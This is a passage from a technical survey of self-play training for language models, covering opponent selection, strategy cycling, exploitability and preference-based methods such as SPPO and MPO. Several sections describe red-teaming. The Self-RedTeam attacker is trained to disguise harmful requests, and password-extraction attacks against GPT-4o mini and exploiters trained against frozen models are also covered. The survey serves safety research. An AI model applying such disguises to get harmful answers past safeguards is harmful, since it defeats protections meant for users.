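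Absolute Zero's separate averages for each role and task type serve a similar purpose. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that GRPO loses its strategic training signal in zero-sum self-play if it normalises both roles' rewards together.

### Choosing an opponent of the right strength

SPIRAL's fixed opponents differed in many ways besides strength. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) varied opponent strength more systematically. In its method, SCO-PAL, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2 model plays six games, including Connect Four, Nim and Liar's Dice, 1,000 times each. A move's score is the fraction of games the player won after making that move in that position. The model first learns to imitate moves that score above one half,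 and then to prefer them to the others.

The opponents were a random player, a copy of the model, and a tree-search program whose strength depends on how many continuations it simulates. Before training, the model won 57 percent of its games against the random player, about half against itself, and between 5 and 35 percent against the search program. Self-play improved the model most. Zhang and colleagues say this is because close games contain many different moves, with good and bad ones in balance, whereas in lopsided games the stronger side keeps winning in the same few ways. Repeating examples from the weakest search opponent until there were as many as in self-play made the results worse, so the amount of data did not explain self-play's advantage.

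*MARSHAL* (2025) also reports problems with training against fixed opponents. Its models overfitted to expert opponents, and the one trained on Kuhn poker became much worse at games other than poker.

| Test opponent | Win rate before training | Win rate after SCO-PAL with self-play |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 54.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.1% | 64.8% |
| Random player | 52.4% | 70.2% |
| Search with 1,000 simulations | 5.8% | 10.6% |

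The last row comes closest to measuring exploitability. The trained model lost every game of Connect Four and Nim to the search program. Since the players took turns to go first, two perfect players would each win 50 percent on average, and the lowest possible score is zero. The trained model was therefore as exploitable as a player can be in both games, although it won 72 and 77 percent of them against GPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the model's regret, which they use to gauge progress towards equilibrium, and found that it fell by a third in Nim, even though the model still lost every game to the search program.

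Zhang and colleagues also ran three rounds of training against earlier versions. The first-round model came from ordinary self-play, the second-round model trained against the original, and the third-round model trained against the first. Performance rose, then fell slightly in the third round. They attribute the drop to overfitting, which may have narrowed the model's range of strategies. Forgetting or cycling could also cause such a drop, and matches among all four versions would help distinguish these explanations. Their cross-play table instead compares training methods, with SCO-PAL beating two rival methods and the untrained model, and the results form a ranking with no loop.

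### Counting cycles in Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) counted cycles using Core War, a 1984 programming game in which short assembly programs called warriors fight for control of a simulated computer. The computer's memory is a ring of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. The warriors take turns executing their instructions, and any warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponent's code. A common tactic is to scatter instructions that stop any process that runs them. Other warriors copy themselves around the memory or search for the opponent before attacking.

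A battle distributes points evenly over time, and the warriors still running at each moment share them equally. A battle between two warriors has two points in total. If one crashes halfway through, the survivor ends with 1.5 points and the loser with 0.5. One warrior defeats another if it scores more on average over 20 battles with random starting positions.

Each run begins with a single warrior. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, then writes new warriors and alters existing ones, and a simulator scores each one in battles against the winners of earlier rounds. The best warrior becomes the next winner. Within a round, the search groups warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they access, and keeps the best in each group. The search did much worse when Kumar and colleagues kept only the single best warrior.

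GPT-4.1 mini's weights stay fixed. Its prompt contains a manual for the programming language and, when it modifies a warrior, that warrior's existing code, but no battle results. All the progress is in the stored programs, which cannot be forgotten the way a network forgets a skill. The experiment therefore gives direct evidence about cycling in a lineage of programs, but only indirect evidence about how a language model's weights would change under the same pressure.

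The main comparison varied the number of past winners, K, that each new warrior had to face. With K = 1 it faced only the latest winner, as in plain self-play, and with K = 10 it faced the last ten. Kumar and colleagues defined a cycle as three warriors of which the first defeats the second, the second the third, and the third the first. Raising K from 1 to 10 cut the total number of cycles across all runs by 77 percent. The work on games would predict this drop, but the percentage alone does not show how common cycles were at K = 1.

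A separate experiment indicates why training against a single opponent works poorly. Kumar and colleagues evolved a specialist against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the specialists defeated 89 percent of these warriors, but on average a single specialist defeated or tied with only 28 percent. In 96 runs of the full procedure with different starting warriors, the winners improved steadily over many rounds against human-written warriors they had never faced. This happened at every value of K, including K = 1, so even plain self-play improved general performance despite its cycles.

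The runs also came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues recorded each winner's score against each of 317 human-written warriors. Over successive rounds, these lists of scores became more similar between runs and changed less from one round to the next within a run. The slowdown within a run is partly a result of the setup, since one new opponent matters less as the list of past winners grows. That does not explain why runs with different starting points approached the same behaviour. Their source code did not converge, so the runs produced different programs that fought in similar ways. The effect was weak and visible only across many runs, and the fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

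Evolving specialists against the final winner of a run could also measure how exploitable that winner is. Specialists beat many human-written warriors, so they would probably beat some of these winners too.

### Archives, ratings and pools of opponents

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) introduced the idea of having a language model write the competitors. One of the paper's games is Car Tag, in which a fast pursuer with a wide turning circle chases a slower but nimbler evader. In the simplest version of the method, GPT-4o improves one program for each side in turn. Another version keeps an archive of programs. A new program enters the archive if the model judges it different from its neighbours. Otherwise, it replaces its nearest neighbour only if it performs better. The archive produced the widest range of good programs, but the differences between methods in a tournament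 of champions were not statistically significant.

Dharna and colleagues ranked the champions by Elo rating, which places all players on a single scale and so cannot represent a loop. The count used in Digital Red Queen would not work here either, because pursuers never play other pursuers. The shortest possible loop involves four programs: pursuer A catches evader B, B escapes pursuer C, C catches evader D, and D escapes A.

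In their other game, about security, language models wrote attacks to extract a password from GPT-4o mini, which was protected by seven levels of defence. The attacks beat the first six levels. The models then wrote new defences, and within ten attempts these stopped all 18 stored attacks used as a test. Dharna and colleagues concluded that automated self-play would probably close weaknesses as soon as it found them. But the stored attacks were not adapted to the new defences. The updated KataGo also beat its original adversary, until researchers trained that adversary further.

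*PolicyEvolve* (2025) keeps a pool of game-playing programs written by language models and adds a new one when it wins 60 percent of its matches against the pool. A program could pass that test while losing every match to one member of the pool. PopuLoRA, as described in *SPADE*, changes model weights instead. It trains populations of teachers and students, each a small add-on to a shared model, and evaluates them across populations.

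*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) includes a cross-play table for a pool of language models competing on mathematics problems. No model dominated, win rates ranged from 10 to 60 percent, and about 41 percent of duels were draws. These figures could come from cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, or from a simple ranking of closely matched models. The paper also compares ways of choosing opponents. Moving gradually towards harder opponents gave 87.8 percent on a mathematics benchmark, concentrating on the hardest gave 86.1, and training a single model without opponents gave 85.7. Both opponent schedules ran for only two rounds, so the difference between them is weak evidence for any general rule about choosing opponents.

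### Opponents trained to exploit a language model

Researchers have begun to test language models the way KataGo was tested, by training an opponent to exploit a frozen copy. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained solely against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, in a game called Trust-and-Split. It did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to gain at the larger model's expense. A similar attempt against GPT-5 nano also succeeded. The attempt failed against agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that led them to reciprocate both cooperation and selfishness. The model trained against these agents learned to cooperate because cooperation earned it the most reward.

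This result shows that finding such weaknesses can require few resources, but not that self-play causes them, because the frozen targets were general-purpose models.

In a small enough game, researchers can measure how exploitable a model is without training an opponent to exploit it. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) uses matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. As in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random with the right probabilities. For each prompt, the author used half of a model's replies to select the opponent's best action and the other half to measure what that action earned. Against six recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the opponent earned between 16 and 56 percent more than its equilibrium payoff. The largest gain fell to 14 percent when the models had access to a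 source of random numbers, which suggests that much of their weakness came from difficulty carrying out a random choice.

### One model as attacker and defender

Self-play also suits safety training, because attackers look for the weaknesses that defenders need to fix. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request, either disguising a harmful one or making a harmless one look suspicious, and the defender answers it. A separate classifier judges the exchange, and the attacker is rewarded if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. In both roles, the model reasons privately before it writes.

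Liu, Jiang and colleagues support the design with a theorem about equilibrium. Suppose a reward model scores every answer between −1 and 1, with harmful answers below zero and a plain refusal at exactly zero. The defender is trained to raise this score and the attacker to lower it. The defender could always score zero by refusing everything, so at a Nash equilibrium it must average at least zero. The attacker also cannot lower that average by switching to another prompt, so no prompt can bring the defender's average score below zero. They call such a defender safe.

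The argument is valid, but its guarantee is weaker than it might seem. A language model samples its answers, so an average reward of zero could come from a mix of helpful and harmful ones. "Harmful" here means whatever the reward model scores as harmful. The reward used in training also differs from the one in the theorem, because it gives the defender credit for refusing harmful requests and adds terms that are not zero-sum, such as a bonus for correct formatting. Training is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge is difficult in practice.

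Tests with outside attacks suggest that the models remained far from an equilibrium. An automated system that plans attacks over several turns succeeded against the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 88 percent of the time before Self-RedTeam training and 80 percent afterwards. The success rate of a method that repeatedly revises a single prompt fell from 30.5 to 18.5 percent. Both attacks adapt to their target, so they are a harder test than a fixed list of prompts, but neither uses a new attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the finished defender.

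Self-play had a larger effect on the variety of attacks. Liu, Jiang and colleagues compared it with training only the attacker against a fixed defender, and used GPT-4o to sort the resulting attacks into 35 known tactics.

| | Attacker trained alone | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks using the commonest tactic | 86.3% | Under 30% |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Perplexity (how unexpected the base model finds the attacks) | 8.62 | 24.74 |

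The self-play attacks were 17.8 percent more diverse, as measured by similarity in meaning. This is probably because a trick that works on a fixed defender keeps working, so the attacker has no reason to try anything else, whereas a defender that is also training soon learns to resist it. However, self-play without the private reasoning step produced the least diverse attacks of all the versions.

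Varied attacks don't rule out cycling. An attacker could rotate among five tactics while the defender forgets and relearns how to counter each one. Matches between attackers from early in training and defenders from late in training would show whether this happens.

The defender also benefited. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, disguised harmful requests from one benchmark succeeded 37 percent of the time after self-play and 51 percent after training on fixed attacks. In both cases, training also included ordinary conversational examples. Self-play without those examples lowered the model's score on a test of conversational quality from 36.9 to 21.0, while self-play with them raised it to 38.1. Training on fixed attacks without the conversational examples lowered the score almost as much, to 22.5, so competition with a copy was not the main cause of the loss.

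### Negotiating bots that drifted from English

Developers mixed ordinary text into self-play long before today's language models. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) trained small neural networks to divide a few books, hats and balls by bargaining in English. Each side had private values for the items, totaling 10 points, and neither side scored anything without a deal. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, then learned to get better deals through reinforcement learning.

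When both negotiators learned at once, their messages moved away from human language. The reward depended only on the deal, so it did not penalize departures from ordinary English that the other network could still interpret. To limit this drift, Lewis and colleagues froze one negotiator as a copy of the imitation model, and after every four reinforcement learning updates they gave the other an update on human dialogues. Because they made both changes together, their results do not show how much each contributed. Some drift remained. The trained network's perplexity on real human messages was 5.86, compared with 5.47 for the model trained only by imitation, so it predicted them slightly less well.

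Freezing the partner also brought back the problem of a fixed opponent. Reinforcement learning raised the negotiator's average score against the frozen partner from 5.4 to 7.1, but its average score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3. The trained negotiators, especially those that also planned ahead, tended to repeat the same demand in new words. The frozen partner often gave in to these repeated demands, but people walked away. The share of human negotiations that ended in a deal dropped from 76.5 to 67.3 percent.

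Larger pretrained models start with much better English, but they may still drift away from it during self-play. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) used a modified version of the same bargaining game and found that the dialogues became less varied and showed no sign of high-level negotiating tactics. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues from earlier experiments that, without human text or human partners, long self-play would not preserve natural language even in a model that starts out fluent, but it does not test this on such a model. The KL penalty used in Self-RedTeam offers some protection.

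### What a proper cycling test would require

The available evidence touches on cycling and exploitability from several directions, but the only direct count of cycles concerns programs.

| System | What training changes | Closest evidence on cycling or forgetting | Closest evidence on exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Red Queen | Programs | Count of three-way cycles | Battles with unseen human-written programs |
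| Foundation Model Self-Play | Programs | Tournaments within each run | New defences against stored attacks |
| SPIRAL | Weights | Matches against a copy from 16 steps earlier | Matches against Gemini |
| SCO-PAL | Weights | Dip in the third round | Matches against a search program |
| Self-RedTeam | Weights | Variety of attacks during training | Adaptive attacks from outside |

A proper test for cycling would save the model at regular intervals throughout training, in several independent runs, and have every checkpoint play every other from the same run in both roles. Ten checkpoints per run would make 45 pairings. With 400 games per pairing, the standard error of a win rate near 50 percent is about 2.5 points, which is too large to detect a true advantage of two points, like those in SPIRAL's table. Detecting one would take about 2,500 games per pairing. Checkpoints further apart in training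 should need fewer games, because their results are likely to be less even.

The full table shows forgetting as well as cycling. If the newest checkpoint loses to an old one that an intermediate checkpoint could beat, the model has forgotten how to beat the old one. Averaging the newest checkpoint's results could hide this, so AlphaStar's developers looked at its lowest win rate against any past checkpoint.

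The next step is to count three-way cycles. These are enough if every pairing has a winner, because any longer cycle includes three checkpoints that form a cycle themselves. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle if C beats A, and A, C and D form one if A beats C. Ten checkpoints give 120 groups of three. A strict ranking would produce no cycles, whereas tossing a coin for each pairing would produce about 30, since two of the eight possible sets of results for three checkpoints are cycles. Reporting the share of groups that form cycles, leaving out near-ties, would make different systems comparable.

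A loop fits cycling in training only if each checkpoint in it beats the one before it and the oldest beats the newest. For a system with different roles, such as attacker and defender, the developer would count loops of four.

Even a table without loops doesn't show how a model would do against opponents that are not in it, as KataGo's nine rounds of attack and defence showed. The last requirement is therefore to test the final checkpoint against an exploiter newly trained to beat it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes such a test for Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play. Exploiters earned about 1.0 points per round against an early checkpoint and less against later ones. These figures are lower bounds, because a better exploiter might have earned more. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* reports a less reassuring result from another two-player game,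 in which a new exploiter eventually won more than half its matches against every policy tested.

It would also be worth training one exploiter against the newest checkpoint and another against a random choice among all saved checkpoints. If the model has been cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors, the second exploiter should gain much less than the first.

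## Self-play on preference comparisons

Self-play can also train a model on qualities that no game engine or answer key can score, such as clarity or helpfulness. Two copies of the model answer the same prompt, and a judge picks the better answer. The judge may be a group of people or a preference model, a network that predicts people's choices. Each answer is a move in a game where one copy's gain is the other's loss, and preferences can go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors.

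### Why a single score cannot represent a cycle

The usual way to train on human preferences avoids the game. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y) such that

P(people prefer y to y′) = e^r(y) ÷ (e^r(y) + e^r(y′))

This formula is called the Bradley–Terry model, and it works like Elo ratings in chess. The language model then learns to write high-scoring answers.

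Scores put all the answers in a single order, but majority preferences may not fit one. Suppose three equal groups of people rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. The table shows the share of people who prefer each row's answer to each column's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| B | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| C | 67% | 33% | 50% |

Three people can each rank answers A, B and C consistently while the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. No scoring of the answers can reproduce this cycle. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50 percent split for every pair, so the language model can learn nothing from these scores. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, if there are no ties, a score can agree with every majority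 only when the majorities contain no cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes a preference model that adds a separate cyclic part to the score, using the decomposition by Balduzzi and colleagues.

A model that always gives answer A loses two to one to a rival that always gives C, and a model that always gives B or C can be beaten in the same way. If the model instead gives each answer a third of the time, every rival wins exactly half the comparisons, because each row of the table averages 50 percent, so the equal mix is the Nash equilibrium. A developer who keeps switching to whichever answer most people prefer to the current one cycles from A to C to B and back to A.

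A cycle does not always lead to a mixed equilibrium. Liu, Long and colleagues give an example in which three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53 percent of the vote, so the equilibrium strategy is to always give the fourth answer. They prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is mixed only when no answer beats all the others.

In a simulation by Liu, Long and colleagues, about 6 percent of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings of three answers produced a cycle. They also proved that if each person draws a ranking at random from a Luce model, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. But the theorem doesn't show that the wider population's preferences are cyclic. In a Luce model, the chance that a random person prefers one answer to another follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the cycles come from asking a limited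 number of people to rank many answers of similar quality.

### Training towards the equilibrium

Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback in 2023. The method trains a preference model that takes two answers as input together, so the model can represent cyclic preferences. It then searches for the policy with the best worst-case result against any other policy, with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. In their algorithm, Nash-MD, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the reference model.

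Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), which Wu and colleagues published in 2024, has no such penalty. Each round has three steps:

1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The preference model estimates how often each answer would beat the current model's other answers.
3. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(η × win rate), where η sets the step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

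A real network can only approximate the third step, but the three-answer example is small enough to calculate exactly. The table starts from a model that gives A half the time. It uses a large step size, η = 6, to make the movement easy to see.

| Round | A | B | C | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 54.2% |
| 4 | 21% | 18% | 61% | 56.6% |
| 9 | 14% | 76% | 10% | 60.9% |
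| 13 | 81% | 15% | 4% | 61.0% |
| Average of rounds 0–13 | 33% | 38% | 29% | 51.5% |

The model's most likely answer goes from A to C to B and back to A, and by round 13 the model is easier to beat than at the start. The average of all 14 versions is close to an equal mix of A, B and C.

Smaller steps slow the cycling, but they don't bring the model to the equilibrium. The product of the three probabilities is highest at the equilibrium, where they are equal, so it measures how close the model is. The three win rates add up to 1.5, so the multiplication in step 3 raises the product by a factor of e^(1.5η). Rescaling then divides each of the three probabilities by at least e^(0.5η), which cancels the increase. The product therefore never rises, so by this measure the model never gets closer to the equilibrium.

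SPPO's rule is a form of mirror descent, in which each update raises the expected reward while staying close to the current policy. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, explain that mirror descent, like fictitious play, guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies produced during training. A laboratory normally releases only the last model it trained, so the guarantee does not cover the released model. Averaging the networks' weights would not produce the same mixture of answers as choosing among stored versions at random.

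Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), by Rosset and colleagues, has the same gap between theory and practice. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented it in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* and point out that the proof covers a mixture of all the versions, while the practical method keeps one checkpoint, so the guarantee does not apply to it. In theory, each exact update also produces a model that wins at least half its comparisons with its predecessor, but this does not rule out cycling, because it is also true of every step around the circle in the table.

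The practical method can still produce a better model. Over three rounds, Tsai and colleagues raised the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against GPT-4o from 31.7 to 45.3 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0. This test compares answers to general instructions and corrects for answer length. GPT-4o also rated the training answers, supplied example answers and judged the test, so some of the gain may reflect its preferences. Each result comes from a single run.

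### Making the last model converge

One way to prevent cycling is to penalize both players by α times their KL divergence from a fixed reference model. Sokota and colleagues proved in 2022 that the last iterate then converges if the step size η is small enough. Each update of their algorithm, magnetic mirror descent, divides the remaining distance to the penalized game's equilibrium by at least 1 + ηα.

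The penalty also changes the equilibrium. In the three-answer example, if the reference is the starting model (50 percent A, 25 percent B and 25 percent C) and α is 0.1, training settles at about 42 percent A, 23 percent B and 35 percent C. A rival that always gives C wins 53 percent of comparisons against the resulting model. A stronger penalty speeds up convergence but keeps the result closer to the reference.

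Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) removes this bias by moving the reference. Once training has settled, the current model becomes the new reference and training starts again. In the example, the second equilibrium is about 34 percent A, 26 percent B and 40 percent C, and the best rival wins only 51 percent of comparisons. Further resets approach the equal mix. Wang, Ma and colleagues proved that the sequence converges to the equilibrium of the original game, provided that training comes close enough to each penalised equilibrium before the reference moves. In practice, it is hard to tell when a language model has reached that point, so MPO replaces the reference after a fixed number of updates. The reference also serves as the opponent, so the method needs only one extra model.

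*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reference fixed and compares penalties to find which works best. Nash-MD works only with reverse KL divergence, which penalises a model for giving answers that the reference would rarely give. Forward KL instead penalises it for dropping answers that the reference would give. RSPO adds either penalty, or both, to SPPO's training loss. In theory, the last iterate still converges, but to the equilibrium of the penalised game.

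Wang, Ma and colleagues regard that as a defect, because the penalised equilibrium does not fully reflect people's preferences. Tang and colleagues regard staying near the reference as protection, because their preference model, a small network of 0.4 billion parameters, may wrongly score answers unlike those it was trained on, and a policy that moves far from the reference could exploit those errors. The better choice depends on how far the developer trusts the preference model. If it is unreliable on unfamiliar answers, reaching its exact equilibrium could make the language model worse.

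Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied optimistic multiplicative weights, a method that needs no penalty, in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*. The method follows SPPO's rule but also extrapolates from the latest change in each answer's win rate, so it can adjust before a cycle turns. After an initial phase, the last iterate approaches the original equilibrium at a steady exponential rate.

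The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every possible answer a nonzero probability. The three-answer example has one, but if we add a nonsense answer that loses to all the others, that answer has zero probability at equilibrium and the guarantee no longer applies. A language model can write many nonsense answers, so the condition is unlikely to hold for its full range of outputs.

| Method | Which model converges | To which equilibrium |
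|---|---|---|
| SPPO and the exact form of DNO | Average of all versions | Original |
| Nash-MD | Last | Penalised, reverse KL only |
| MPO | Last | Original, if each penalised game is nearly solved |
| RSPO | Last | Penalised, with a choice of penalty |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Last | Original, if an equilibrium uses every answer |

### Results in Kuhn poker and in language models

Wang, Ma and colleagues demonstrated the problem in Kuhn poker, a game small enough that they could measure a policy's distance from equilibrium. They plotted this distance over training for standard deep reinforcement learning methods and found that the last iterate converged poorly. This confirms that the theoretical concern applies to neural networks in a simple game, but the experiment did not measure how much cycling occurs in preference training.

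For language models, Wang, Ma and colleagues measured answer quality. They trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on safety prompts for three rounds of MPO. A separate model scored how unsafe the answers were, and GPT-4o compared them with the starting model's answers.

| Model | Unsafety score (lower is safer) | GPT-4o prefers it to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | – |
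| MPO, round 1 | −3.76 | 51.8% |
| MPO, round 2 | −8.96 | 69.9% |
| MPO, round 3 | −11.38 | 79.5% |
| Same number of prompts, no self-play | −4.18 | 30.1% |

Wang, Ma and colleagues attribute the weaker result without self-play to overfitting to the opponent. In another comparison, keeping the reference fixed throughout training also gave worse results than updating it. The effect was much smaller with Llama-3-8B and general prompts, where the average over six benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 34.0 percent in four rounds.

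These figures show that MPO improves models, but not that it stops them from cycling, because GPT-4o compared each round's model only with the starting model. Cycles are also unlikely in safety comparisons, since most judges would rank answers from safe to unsafe in roughly the same order.

RSPO's results are also about answer quality. Compared with SPPO, it raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 28.5 to 35.4 percent for Mistral-7B and from 38.8 to 43.7 percent for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. A stronger forward KL penalty made answers shorter, a reverse KL penalty raised the win rate without length correction, and Mistral did best with both penalties. These gains could come from protection against the preference model's errors rather than from reduced cycling.

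### How often judges are really intransitive

The choice between the last model and the average matters little if real judges hardly ever produce cycles. There is little evidence on how often human judges do. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences exists. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built a test set from existing ratings by changing the criterion from pair to pair. For example, A might beat B on honesty and B beat C on helpfulness, while C beats A on honesty. This test set can show whether a preference model can learn cycles, but not how often cycles occur in people's preferences.

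Researchers have measured intransitivity more thoroughly in model judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked two OpenAI models to compare answers from sets of three language models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0 to 8.5 percent of instructions, depending on the set. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive on 21 to 23 percent. Much of this intransitivity came from position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences on more than 96 percent of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were sometimes intransitive even when order made no difference.

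When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. This supports ranking whole models, but a policy chooses its answer to each prompt separately, so it can cycle on a few prompts even when its average results show no cycles. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents, which gives 56 groups of three summaries per document. Only 0.8 to 4.1 percent of all the groups formed cycles, but these were spread unevenly across documents. Between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle, and in the worst case 30 percent of a document's groups formed cycles.

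These cycles could be real preferences or mistakes. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats them mainly as random errors and removes unreliable judgments before training, though it accepts that answers with different strengths can produce real cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that no single ranking with random noise could explain the preferences of any model it tested. Its test also counts inconsistencies milder than cycles. For example, a judge that prefers A to B 70 percent of the time, B to C 70 percent, and A to C only 60 percent fails the test, even though its preferences form no cycle.

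The distinction may not matter much for a model in training, because if a fixed preference model has learned a cycle from noisy data, the policy will encounter the same cycle every time it trains on that prompt. Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the competing models were similar in quality, as they always are in self-play. So cycling on some prompts is plausible, but the low overall rates of intransitivity for strong judges suggest that most of the game is transitive.

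### Self-play against a model's own old answers

SPIN (Chen et al., 2024) replaces the judge with a fixed rule that human-written answers are always preferred to the model's. In each round, the latest model answers a set of prompts. A new version then learns to raise the probability of the human answers relative to the model-written ones, and it becomes the opponent for the next round. The target is the fixed distribution of human answers, so there is no cycle of preferences for the model to follow.

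SPIN can still be unstable. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces one cause to SPIN's training objective, which uses the change in each answer's log-probability from the old model to the new one. The objective rewards a large gap between the change for the human answer and the change for the old model's answer. If the old model already writes the same answer as the human, the two changes are equal, so the gap is zero whatever the new weights are and nothing in the objective keeps the model where it is.

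Under this objective, a model can also make human answers less likely, as long as it reduces the likelihood of its old answers by more. Wang, Chen and colleagues observed this in SPIN's first round, when the score for human answers fell even as the gap between it and the score for the old answers widened.

Their alternative, SPACE, trains the model to classify each answer separately as human or generated. This raises the probability of human answers and, independently, lowers that of generated ones. If the two distributions match, any move away from them makes the classification worse, so training favours staying there. Wang, Chen and colleagues proved that, if training fully minimises the objective, a model that reaches the human distribution remains there in later rounds.

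They compared the methods on Mistral-7B using 50,000 human answers. The averages cover ten benchmarks, including GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems.

| Round | SPIN, average | SPACE, average | SPIN, GSM8K | SPACE, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.4% | 48.4% | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 48.5% | 50.2% | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 51.5% | 32.9% | 45.4% |
| 3 | 49.3% | 51.8% | 40.3% | 45.6% |
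| 4 | 48.6% | 52.0% | 34.9% | 45.8% |
| 5 | 48.6% | 52.4% | 34.7% | 46.0% |

SPIN's mathematics score rose and fell by several points between rounds, while SPACE's kept rising. The vanishing gap may not explain SPIN's fluctuations, because the proof applies to a model whose answers already match the human ones, and a model whose gap is still widening is far from that point. The falling probability of human answers is at least as likely to be the cause. The fluctuations also don't establish cycling, because a benchmark score can return to an earlier level without the model returning to an earlier policy.

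## How a proposer's reward is computed and what it favours

In a proposer–solver loop, the proposer's reward shapes which tasks the model learns to write, and so what the solver practises. Ideally, the reward for a task would equal how much training on it improves the solver's performance, a quantity called learning progress. Measuring this directly means training a copy of the solver on each small group of tasks and then testing the copy, which takes a lot of compute. Absolute Zero defines its ideal reward as the expected improvement from training on a task, but the reward it actually computes depends only on the solve rate s. Many other systems also use s, because estimating it takes only a few attempts.

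### The formulas and the reasons for them

The simplest rule makes the two roles opponents. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, the proposer's reward is minus the solver's average score. For tasks that the solver either passes or fails, this is equivalent to

reward = 1 − s

because training compares each proposal with the average one, so adding 1 to every reward changes nothing. The solver gains what the proposer loses, as in the games that self-play theory covers best. But the proposer earns most when the solver always fails, and an impossible task guarantees that. Among the published examples, a request from iteration 1,000 asks for a submarine that can dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank. The system uses a KL penalty and an added quality score to discourage nonsense, but both roles receive the quality score, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

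Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, dealt with the same problem in agents that learn to find their way through mazes. An adversary that designs mazes to minimise the agent's score can simply wall off the goal. They therefore added a second agent, the antagonist, and gave the adversary a reward that they call regret:

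regret = antagonist's score − first agent's score

If neither agent can reach the goal, both score the same and the adversary earns nothing. It earns more by building mazes that the antagonist can solve but the first agent can't yet. In practice, both agents try each maze several times, and the adversary receives the antagonist's best score minus the first agent's average. Dennis and colleagues found that this made the reward less noisy.

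Absolute Zero keeps 1 − s but pays nothing at the extremes, where the solver learns little:

reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

This reward equals Dennis and colleagues' estimate of regret when one model plays both agents. The estimate is the best score from several attempts minus the average score, s. If each attempt is pass-or-fail, the best score is 1 when any attempt succeeds and 0 when none does. The reward is therefore 1 − s for a task the model solves at least once and 0 for a task it never solves.

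Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, chose a rule that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time:

reward = 2 × min(s, 1 − s)

*R-Diverse* gives the same rule without the factor of 2, which matters only because it changes the size of the reward relative to the penalty that both systems subtract for repeated questions. Huang and colleagues justify the peak with an earlier result that the KL divergence between the current solver and an optimal one is at least s(1 − s) ÷ 2β², where β sets the strength of regularisation in training. The numerator is the variance of a pass-or-fail score, which is largest when s is one half. A task with mixed results therefore leaves the solver room to change, but the bound does not show whether the change would help with any other task.

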